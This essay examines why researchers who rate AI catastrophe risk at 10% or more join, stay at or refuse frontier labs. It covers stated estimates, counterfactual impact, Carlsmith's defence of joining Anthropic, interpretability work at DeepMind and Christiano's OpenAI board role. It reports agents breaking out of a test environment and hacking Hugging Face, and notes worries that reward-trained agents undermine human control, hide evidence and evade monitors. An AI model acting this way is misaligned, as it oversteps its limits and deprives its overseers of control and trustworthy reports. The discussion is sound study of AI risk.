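# Why researchers who expect AI catastrophe join, stay at or refuse frontier labs

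## Who the pessimists are and what their numbers mean

Several researchers and executives at the companies building the most capable AI say publicly that their technology has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, by which many of them mean human extinction. Most of them still work there, and at least two joined after forming that view. Others who see a similar danger have resigned over it, or argue that nobody who is worried should take a job at these companies.

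The disagreement reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then there. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

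Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* likened this to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of disaster and that the company has no fix. The comparison shows how strange the position looks from outside, but it is imperfect because Boeing could remove the danger by grounding its own plane, while no single AI company can halt the whole industry.

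Critics suspect a marketing motive, since Anthropic was then weeks away from selling shares to the public. But Coxon had just quit the company, and he wrote that executives voice fears in private that they play down in the press. And Axios notes that prominent people in the field had been giving figures similar to Hubinger's for years.

### Alignment, loss of control and self-improvement

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes "goal alignment" from "value alignment". Goal alignment means that a system tries to do its current task. Value alignment means that it also behaves well when its instructions conflict or don't cover the situation, or when the situation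 is unlike any in its training.

Value alignment is the harder of the two, because developers can reward good behaviour only in the situations they thought to include. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but overstepped other limits that their training should have taught them to respect.

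Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems, which people might or might not survive. Today's models cannot cause loss of control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Hubinger also rates the risk from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, and his 10% estimate is for systems that do not exist yet.

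Of the possible routes to such systems, researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. The labs have automated some of this research. OpenAI said in September 2026 that agents handle much of its researchers' troubleshooting, but that people still choose the research priorities. Fortune (2026) reports that a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

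Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, explained the fear in September 2026 when he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Once AI does all the research, a better algorithm immediately yields more and better automated researchers, which then look for the next one. The loop could stall, because each advance may be harder to find than the last and computing power is limited. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, the first six months of full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since 2017, when the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared. He thinks full automation could take from several months to several years.

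Speed matters because current methods for checking a model are slow and getting weaker. Developers train agents to collect as much reward as they can, and Christiano warns that this could teach an agent to undermine human control and hide the evidence. OpenAI's main safeguard is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Engineers also can't learn by trial and error from a failure that leaves nobody able to correct the system.

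### The estimates

A catastrophe estimate, or "p(doom)" in the field's slang, is the probability a person publicly or privately states that AI will cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Ideally, the estimate includes a date by which this would happen. In this debate, a pessimist is someone whose public estimate is about 10% or more.

Christiano was already giving double-digit estimates in 2023, but by 2026 he thought the danger was nearer. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, but now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy before he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its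 model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports the estimate that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave on stage in Washington. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, describes the video.

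| Person and role | Date | Estimate | Event | Horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, new member of OpenAI's nonprofit board | September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year and three years | His announcement |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Axios |
| Joe Carlsmith, about to join Anthropic | November 2025 | "Double-digit" | Destruction of humanity's entire future | None given | Carlsmith |
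| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | 17 September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Neel Nanda, research scientist, Google DeepMind | Reported 29 September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported | The Jerusalem Post |

Some insiders are plainly worried but give no number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but that at the current "frankly terrifying" pace humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) includes his post. Pachocki calls for slowdowns and gives no figure either.

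### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Hardly any two of the five answered the same question, so their figures don't show that Amodei, at 25%, is the gloomiest or that Hubinger is one of the calmer ones.

The estimates differ first in the event they describe. When asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hates, Amodei also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". That and his 25% for a bad outcome add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so either his bad outcomes include some well short of extinction or the split was only rough. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese-language write-up of a later interview, gives his estimate as 10–25% and the event as the collapse of civilisation.

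How much the event matters is clearest when one person answers several versions of the question at once. Christiano did so in 2023, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out his answers:

- AI takeover: 22%
- most humans die because of an AI takeover: 11%
- most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI: 9%
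- humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI: 46%

The last figure is the sum of the 22%, the 9% and another 15% for other bad outcomes, such as a permanent dystopia. A journalist could accurately have reported Christiano's p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. On a podcast that year, he gave a 10–20% chance of AI takeover and, separately, perhaps "50/50" odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level. TechRadar reported only the 50% in its headline.

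The horizons differ just as much. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", about four years away, and Hubinger of "the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger accurately and a few lines later turns his estimate into a 10% chance of destruction by 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only a little over 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so the slip more than doubles the near-term danger. (An even spread is itself unlikely, since the danger depends on when self-improving systems arrive.)

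Christiano is the only one of the five to give two horizons, which makes it possible to see how his risk changes over time. Picture 100 equally likely futures. Catastrophe strikes in 4 of them during the first year and in 15 by the end of the third, so 11 go wrong in the second or third year. If the first year passes safely, 96 futures remain, and the risk over the following two years is

(0.15 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 11.5%

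That is nearly 6% a year, compared with 4% in the first. Given these numbers, a quiet year would be no reason to relax, although Christiano would presumably revise them as he learned more.

Comparing Christiano with Hubinger requires assuming that Christiano still thinks, as he did in 2023, that about half of AI takeovers would kill most people. His 15% for loss of control would then imply roughly a 7.5% chance of mass death within three years. Hubinger's 10% covers a decade, so Christiano could well be the more pessimistic. But his estimate of half is three years old, "most people" is not everyone, and Hubinger said only that his figure was above 10%.

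Estimates also rest on different assumptions about how the world will respond. Christiano calls his 2026 figures "all-things-considered", so they allow for whatever governments and companies are likely to do. In 2023 he said that his 22% for takeover might be 50% if nobody made any policy effort to prevent it, though he added that "no effort" was hard to define. Hubinger doesn't specify in his short post whether his estimate allows for such efforts. If a forecast is low because the forecaster expects other people to be alarmed and act, it is a poor argument against alarm.

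All of these estimates are rough. Christiano has said that his might be 33% one day and 66% the next. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such figures is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios. Answers can also change with the wording of the question. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question named loss of control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The second estimate should have been lower, because loss of control is only one way such an outcome could happen. The estimates are good evidence that these people take catastrophe seriously, but weak evidence about which of them is the most worried.

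### Total risk and one person's effect on it

Even a precise estimate of the risk of catastrophe would not be enough for a researcher to decide where to work, because it covers the total risk from every company and government together. The decision depends on the much smaller counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if the researcher takes the job and what would have happened otherwise.

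The effect of taking a job at a frontier lab is the probability of catastrophe if the person takes the job minus the probability if they don't. The second probability has to account for who would fill the post instead and what the person would do elsewhere. If it is 15%, a useful safety researcher might lower the risk to 14.999% by joining, while one whose work mostly helps the company build stronger models faster might raise it to 15.001%. Both could sincerely say that their p(doom) is 15%, so that figure doesn't show whether their joining would raise or lower the risk.

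A high total risk raises the stakes. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, changing its probability by a thousandth of a percentage point would amount to 80,000 lives in expectation. That would justify a career that lowered the risk by that much and condemn one that raised it by the same amount. Whether a given job lowers or raises the risk depends on facts about the job, which can't be inferred from the total.

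Carlsmith distinguishes the total risk from AI, Anthropic's effect, and his own effect. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. He also thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, because the field looks worse to him without it. He is less sure of this than he would like, and grants that the comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. As for individuals, he writes that, as a first approximation, someone who joins an institution strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm, though a particular job can have the opposite effect. He adds that a good expected effect may not settle whether taking part is morally permissible.

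People with similar fears have made five different choices. Hubinger and Carlsmith work on safety inside a lab. Christiano has joined a board to oversee one. Amodei continues to compete while saying "We need to slow down", as he told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Pachocki takes a similar position at OpenAI, as did the more than 1,300 lab employees who signed a July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Coxon resigned and urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet. Others refuse lab jobs altogether, often because they hope for what Carlsmith calls capability restraint (slowing or halting frontier AI development, especially by enforceable agreement) and think outsiders are better placed to bring it about.

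## Doing safety work inside the company

On 3 November 2025, shortly before he started at Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith published the most detailed defence of taking a safety job at a frontier lab. He raises most of the objections to his move himself. He writes that working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, and that he finds this plausible enough to be worth testing by going there.

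### Writing Claude's constitution

Carlsmith took a job helping to design Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behavior Anthropic wants the model to have. He expects such documents, more generally called "model specifications" or "specs", to matter more as AI systems surpass human abilities and gain influence in society. He also thinks his background, including graduate study in philosophy, suits him to the work. He has since helped to write the constitution.

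Carlsmith considers the objection that a constitution does little good if the model ignores it. Most of the existential risk from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their specification, and better wording would do little to reduce that risk. In one version of the objection, the wording is easy because anyone can write "seriously, do not take over the world" as rule number one, and the hard part is building an AI that obeys any rule at all. In another, the wording is hard too, because a powerful system might follow an instruction to the letter with disastrous results, as in the story of King Midas, but developers are on course to fail to make AI obey before the wording matters. Carlsmith gives both some weight and finds the first more convincing.

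He replies that a model could do catastrophic harm while obeying its specification. He adds that there is a wide grey area between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience, which may also affect the chance of a takeover. The specification's content may change how well training can make a model follow it, and it matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He would also not be surprised if such documents mattered in ways he has not foreseen.

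These replies show that the work has some value, but not that it deals with the main danger. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the misalignment risk came from models that ignore their constitution. Perfect drafting could then remove at most the other 10%, unless it also made models more obedient. Much therefore depends on the link between wording and obedience. Carlsmith says only that he expects important interactions between the two, and that the job should let him see both sides.

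He also joined Anthropic to learn. He had spent much of the previous year writing up his best plan for solving alignment, at what he calls a high level of abstraction. At Anthropic he could find out what the plan was missing and work with some of the people most likely to carry out something like it. He expected to gain from this even if he didn't stay. If work on the constitution didn't suit him, he could imagine moving to other work at the company, such as studying how AI might cause a catastrophe or getting AI systems to do alignment research.

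### Whether Anthropic does more good than harm

A more basic objection is that frontier labs make the world more dangerous by racing each other and bringing powerful AI sooner, so nobody should work at one. Carlsmith believes Anthropic does more good than harm because a company at the frontier can do useful things that others can't easily do, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can run alignment research on the most capable models and publish the results, or demonstrate alarming model behaviour before it causes damage. It can also set an example for the industry and argue for regulation and pauses. At the right moment, it could put a lot of AI labour into alignment research.

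Anthropic's safety staff produce work of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published six days before Carlsmith's post, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Evan Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report independently. Another example is Anthropic's "blackmail exercise", which produced an alarming demonstration of what a misaligned model might do. A member of the company's alignment-science team said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

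Neither project obviously cost Anthropic any sales. Other items on Carlsmith's list could cost a great deal, above all supporting a pause that applied to Anthropic itself. In a footnote, he says he is wary of any story of impact that relies on the company acting well at crippling commercial cost. This caveat matters because, without the expensive items, the list contains only research, public warnings and setting a good example, which would have to outweigh everything Anthropic adds to the race. Carlsmith believes the good outweighs the harm, but he gives no figure for either.

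He also says that the question is not decisive for him. Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, a particular person could still lower the risk by working there. He gives Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who also works on AI safety at Anthropic, as examples of people whose choice to work there looks right to him. He knows others doing good work, in his view, at institutions much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. This rests on a "reasonably strong intuition" about people he knows, and readers who don't know them can't check it. Still, the distinction is sound as far as consequences go. (He also thinks it morally right, and not just useful, for at least some of these people to work where they do, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.)

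### The case for restraint, and the crowd at Anthropic

Some people accept all this but still think safety research is the wrong priority. They think the field should concentrate on capability restraint, and work on it from outside the labs, which have strong reasons to resist restraint. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that many proposed slowdowns are meant to give researchers time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, so someone still has to do that research. A very long or indefinite pause might not depend on technical progress in the medium term, but he doesn't think the world should rely entirely on getting one.

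He also doubts that outsiders are always better placed to bring about restraint. A lab can make restraint more likely by developing good practices for judging danger, sharing credible evidence of danger, and supporting suitable regulation.

The reply about buying time justifies dividing the work between restraint and research, but it doesn't show that the next researcher should do the research, or do it inside a company. The reply about promoting restraint from within is weaker. A rule strict enough to stop Anthropic from training its next model would be very expensive for the company, and Carlsmith has already said that he is wary of counting on Anthropic in such cases.

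Carlsmith has less of an answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety. He lists what might go wrong:

- groupthink, and unhealthy competition for status
- reluctance to criticise Anthropic in public
- people working there who would be more useful at nonprofits, in government or at other labs
- too much of the field depending on one company

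He grants that the concern is real and even that it counts towards thinking Anthropic does more harm than good. But he thinks Anthropic is notably the best place for his work on specifications, and he sees benefits in having colleagues with the same focus. Beyond that, he writes that he is "mostly just biting the bullet".

He also expects the company to affect his judgement, since people absorb the views of those around them. He thinks it helps that he published his main views before joining, and he plans to keep talking to people who see things differently. But he won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because he sees no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance. He acknowledges that owning shares could bias him. He also negotiated terms for his public writing.

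Outsiders might also read his arrival as an endorsement of Anthropic, and he wrote the post partly to limit that. He feels more comfortable there than he would at some of its competitors because he thinks better of its attitude to safety, but he suspects he would have pushed harder than it has for some forms of regulation. He also notes evidence that early investors came away believing Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. If the company made that commitment and broke it, he says, people should trust its other safety commitments less. He adds that Anthropic has taken costly steps in the past to avoid pushing the frontier.

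### What Carlsmith concedes

After the defence in his post, Carlsmith writes that no developer has a plan for building superintelligence that would reduce the risk of catastrophe to a level that a prudent and coordinated civilisation would accept. He says his own best plan relies either on luck or on AIs finding the solution.

Getting lucky would mean that aligning superintelligent systems does not require rapid, significant advances in scientific understanding. Otherwise, researchers would have to use AIs that fall short of superintelligence to make huge amounts of progress quickly. They would have little experience with these AIs and would find the AIs' work harder and harder to check, and some of the AIs might be trying to undermine human control. The researchers also could not learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most, and they would be under intense commercial and geopolitical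 pressure. Carlsmith thinks the plan is more promising than some prominent critics do, but still "nowhere near good enough". Working through it in detail made him more pessimistic.

He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI currently justify the existential risk of developing superintelligence. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safer methods. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else might build it anyway, but he points out that people can use this as an excuse when they just want to take part.

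Because of that justification, Carlsmith doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. Some people compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. On that view, Anthropic should stop, as it wants everyone to do. He replies that this makes sense only if the other racers' choices are suitably linked to Anthropic's, and some competitors have indicated they would race regardless. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

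Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic, his new employer, could itself help to cause human extinction. He also holds that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would forbid what Anthropic is trying to do.

### The reception

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI risk, one commenter found Carlsmith's post incredible, writing that it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" even though Carlsmith concludes the opposite. The commenter thought the counterarguments were much weaker than the concerns they were meant to answer, and accused Carlsmith of straining to justify a job he already knew to be unconscionable.

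Another reader answered that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections and the replies differently. The critic still objected that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious option of working against the companies, for instance by pressing for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator.

The critic counted 16 readers who disagreed with the critical comment and 3 who agreed, compared with 6 who disagreed with Carlsmith's post and 3 who agreed. The critic found this odd. A third reader explained that people could disagree with the post and also reject the suggestion that its author was rationalising an immoral decision. There were too few votes to show much about opinion in the field.

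Someone can believe that nobody should be building superintelligence and, without contradiction, take a job at a company that is trying to build it, if the company will continue either way and the job lowers the risk. Carlsmith's concessions are about whether anyone should be building superintelligence, but his decision depends on whether those two conditions hold.

The complaint about alternatives is harder to answer. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he declines to explain his thinking on that question, so nobody else can judge the counterfactual effect of his move. He may well have good private reasons. A supportive commenter pointed out that outsiders can't see much of what matters in a career decision, such as how well someone fits a team. But the post doesn't show that drafting a constitution is a better use of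 Carlsmith's time than campaigning for a treaty, and a researcher in a different position would have to make that comparison afresh before adopting his conclusion.

### Hubinger and Marks

Ten months later, in September 2026, two of Carlsmith's colleagues made much shorter statements in reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation. Axios quotes Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, as writing that he believed the company was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to". PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) adds that he was worried about rapid progress and AI improving itself. Carlsmith had said much the same before he joined Anthropic.

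Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that developers have methods that nudge AIs towards better behaviour but none that can robustly align them. He wrote that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. This is close to Carlsmith's hope of getting the AIs to solve the problem. Nolan reports that the company and OpenAI both hope more powerful models will work out how to build safer ones, and that Pachocki had recently expressed the idea.

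Marks also claims that more senior staff at AI developers are generally more concerned. In 2025, Carlsmith had the impression that he worried substantially more about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders. Opinion may have shifted in the ten months between the two accounts, or Carlsmith, who had not yet started working there, may have misjudged it.

Marks says he works on safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will reduce the chance of extinction-level outcomes. He doesn't say how his research would do this or by how much, whether it also helps the company build stronger models faster, or whether he could do it somewhere else. Hubinger gives no reason for staying in his post, unless his remark that Anthropic is trying its best counts as one. The two posts are better evidence of how worried insiders are than of how much good they do by staying,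 though it would be unfair to expect a full defence in a social media reply.

The posts themselves may have done some good. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that this warning differed from earlier ones partly because Hubinger, Marks and a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, publicly supported it. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". This fits Carlsmith's view that people inside a lab can be credible witnesses to danger. But it took a resignation to prompt the replies, and Lichtenberg gives much of the credit to timing, since the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year.

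### How research gets into a product

Marks did not explain how a safety researcher's work changes what a company does. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did so in an interview that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in September 2025. Nanda leads a team in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

Nanda thinks many useful safety measures that no one opposes will happen very late, or never, unless a safety team pushes for them. He says companies are "not efficient markets internally", because staff are busy and nobody has the job of searching the whole company for missed opportunities. He used to suspect that a safety team could change very little, a view he now thinks is badly wrong. He had reasoned that someone at the company would already be working on any safety measure that made money, and that nobody would allow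 one that didn't.

When engineers find a fault in a model, they tend to fix it in a hurry, usually by adding training examples that correct it. This often works, but Nanda doesn't expect it to work for deception. He wants other tools, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, to be ready by the time a model shows deception, and he doubts that commercial incentives alone would produce them. For the same reason, he likes company policies that name a dangerous capability in advance and test for it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for its ability to help with cyberattacks, which gave staff a reason to develop safeguards before the danger became serious.

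A technique that works in a research paper may never reach a product. According to Nanda, decision-makers will want to know whether it solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse, what it costs to run and how hard it is to install. A monitor that catches criminals is no use if it also keeps interrupting ordinary users, and academic papers often omit tests for this.

Outsiders most often overlook the difficulty of installing a safety technique in the company's code. Nanda imagines finding the concept "be ethical" inside Gemini and turning it up. This would take very little extra computation, but engineers would have to change complex, highly optimised code that many other teams depend on, and those teams would have reason to object. A separate program that only reads the model's output would meet less resistance.

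This gives insiders an advantage. They know which tests the product teams trust, including some that the company doesn't publish, and they can work directly with the models. They can also hand over finished code, which is far easier for a busy team to accept than a request to write it. Nanda advises outside researchers to produce work convincing enough that a lab's safety team will take it further, and he praises the outside groups METR and Redwood Research for talking to lab staff throughout their projects.

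Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic before Carlsmith and whose wife co-founded the company, makes a similar case. He argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that only a competitive frontier company can reduce the risk in certain ways, though he thinks outside groups have their own advantages and can achieve just as much.

Nanda's account supports having safety researchers inside every frontier lab, but it doesn't show how many a lab needs or whether one more would make a difference. He is sceptical of people who join a lab just because they care about safety and assume that this will make things go well. In Wiblin's highlights of the interview, he says that joining this way is probably better than nothing, but that they would do much better with a plan. Most of those who have an effect at DeepMind do it by producing good research for the few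 senior people who deal with the rest of the company. He thinks many people would achieve little at labs with less interest in safety. The exceptions are those who can navigate an organisation, spot opportunities and keep their own opinions when everyone around them disagrees.

None of this depends on a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe. In the 2025 interview Nanda refused to give a number, partly because he thought people put too much weight on prominent researchers' guesses and partly because he didn't think it would much change what the field should do. He thought alignment might turn out to be easy or nearly impossible, and he wanted plans for both. By September 2026 he was willing to put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

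Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, is more hopeful than Carlsmith. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) They differ on whether researchers will see problems coming, which affects how much the work is worth. In an interview recorded in December 2025 and summarised by Wiblin, Shah expects that they will. He sees some risk that methods will fail once AIs become powerful enough to take over, but he thinks researchers can already make progress on the underlying difficulties by trying methods and improving them. His team has moved in that direction, and Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they now concentrate more on getting their methods into production.

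If Shah is right, what a team learns from today's models should largely carry over to later ones, and a lab is a natural place to learn it. Carlsmith fears that the failures that matter most will allow no second attempt. In that case, a method could work well in every earlier product and then fail on the first system capable of taking over, with little warning from years of successful use.

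## Joining to oversee or influence the company

A safety researcher can build a monitor for an AI model, but other people decide whether to install it and whether to release the model. Some pessimists conclude that they could do more good closer to those decisions. On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano acted on this reasoning by joining the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He said publicly at the time that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable.

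### The post

Christiano is a director of the OpenAI Foundation and a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models, according to the Foundation's announcement. He isn't an OpenAI employee and doesn't manage any part of the company. The Foundation, a charity, owns only about a quarter of the business's shares but controls it through a special right to appoint and replace all of its directors. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described Christiano as joining both boards, which overstates his position in the business.

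The two boards have nearly the same members. When Christiano arrived, nine people sat on both, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only Foundation director without a vote on the company board, and Christiano became the second. This gives both men some distance from the business, though the other nine directors could outvote them. Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and which oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI.

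Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later went to work for the US government, where he helped to evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities. He remains a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. A drawback of the appointment is that the government loses his help in testing every developer's models, including those of companies where he has no influence.

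### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives his reasons in under a page. Put in order, they run roughly as follows:

1. AI could soon take over AI research entirely. OpenAI has predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, though Christiano is very uncertain about the timing.
2. Automated research might then accelerate itself fast enough to produce superintelligence.
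3. Training agents to maximise reward may lead them to seek power and undermine human control, and recent incidents suggest that this is more than a theoretical worry.
4. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, humans will permanently lose control of it, and most people could die.
5. The industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.
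6. Reaching an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, but a frontier developer can reduce the risk by itself and prepare the ground for coordination.
7. OpenAI could therefore reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he wants to help it do so.

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the day before, could accept nearly all of this and still think he was right to leave. Christiano differs from people who resign mainly in his view of what one developer can achieve. He lists stronger safety measures (including slower development where necessary), openness about the evidence of danger and how well the safeguards work, and efforts towards shared standards. OpenAI could start on any of these without waiting for a treaty or its competitors.

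Christiano himself says, though, that even if OpenAI behaved well, the risk would remain unacceptably high until governments and other developers also acted. Someone who prefers to campaign for restraint could ask why he doesn't work on coordination directly, especially since he already had a government post. He doesn't address that question, but his best answer is probably that governments and rivals need evidence and workable standards before they can coordinate, and that a frontier developer is well placed to supply both.

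The argument also lacks a premise about Christiano himself. OpenAI could have great power to reduce the risk and still ignore one new director. His counterfactual effect depends on how much he raises the chance that the company acts well and on how much its acting well would achieve. As a formula,

reduction in risk = (chance OpenAI acts well with him − chance without him) × reduction in risk if it does

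Suppose that the board could cut the total risk by one percentage point by acting well, and that Christiano's presence raises the chance of this from 20% to 22%. He would then reduce the risk by 0.02 points, or one chance in 5,000. Because the risk is of catastrophe, that would be an excellent use of anyone's time. But if the other directors would have done the same without him, his presence would have no effect, however dangerous the technology. Christiano gives neither number and promises only "expertise and assistance".

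He writes that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The only evidence he offers in OpenAI's favour is that its leaders and the other members of the board and the committee take these issues seriously, which he finds encouraging.

OpenAI may still benefit from his reputation. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports that he joined while the company was facing scrutiny over a series of break-ins its agents had carried out without its researchers' knowledge. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. The appointment offered reassurance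 as soon as OpenAI announced it, but any reduction in risk would come later and depend on what the company does with his advice.

### What the committee can stop

The committee started out much weaker than it is now. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). It could only advise against a launch, and Altman, the chief executive responsible for the launch, would be present for the discussion.

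OpenAI's safety committee later gained the power to stop a launch. OpenAI put that power into a formal agreement in October 2025, when it changed its corporate structure after a year of reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, OpenAI confirmed that the committee already had, and would keep, the authority to require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The committee can do this even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The Foundation could still weaken the committee, but it must notify the attorney general before making any material change to these powers.

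Formally, this is a strong check. Сизов's Ukrainian-language report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra, which OpenAI had launched shortly before Christiano's appointment. It adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents. If the committee does have the final say, it presumably approved Astra after the July attack on Hugging Face, and outsiders don't know what it asked for before approving the model.

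Some readers of Christiano's statement doubted that the power would work in practice, since a company can ignore its own governance rules. OpenAI's history gives some grounds for this doubt. In November 2023 four directors of the nonprofit dismissed Altman, as they had the authority to do, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said they had concluded they couldn't believe what he told them, which made it impossible for the board to oversee the company independently. A committee that relies on the company for its information could have the same problem. The agreement with California makes some difference, because a company that overrode the committee now would also be breaking a commitment to a state law-enforcement official.

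Another objection is that a veto on releases comes too late. One reader of the statement welcomed the committee's power to delay a launch but thought it would do little to prevent extinction, because most of that danger comes from training a model and running it inside the company. This is a problem for Christiano because his own argument is about AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI could use such systems internally for months, each helping to build a more capable successor, and one could escape human control before the committee was ever asked to approve a release.

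How serious the gap is depends on the committee's other powers. "Safety measures" could include tighter monitoring of internal agents or limits on what they can access, and the Foundation describes the committee's remit as covering all of OpenAI. But the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release, and it includes no power to stop a training run. The full Foundation board could force the company to stop one by replacing its directors, but that would be drastic, and most of those voting would be directors deciding on their own removal.

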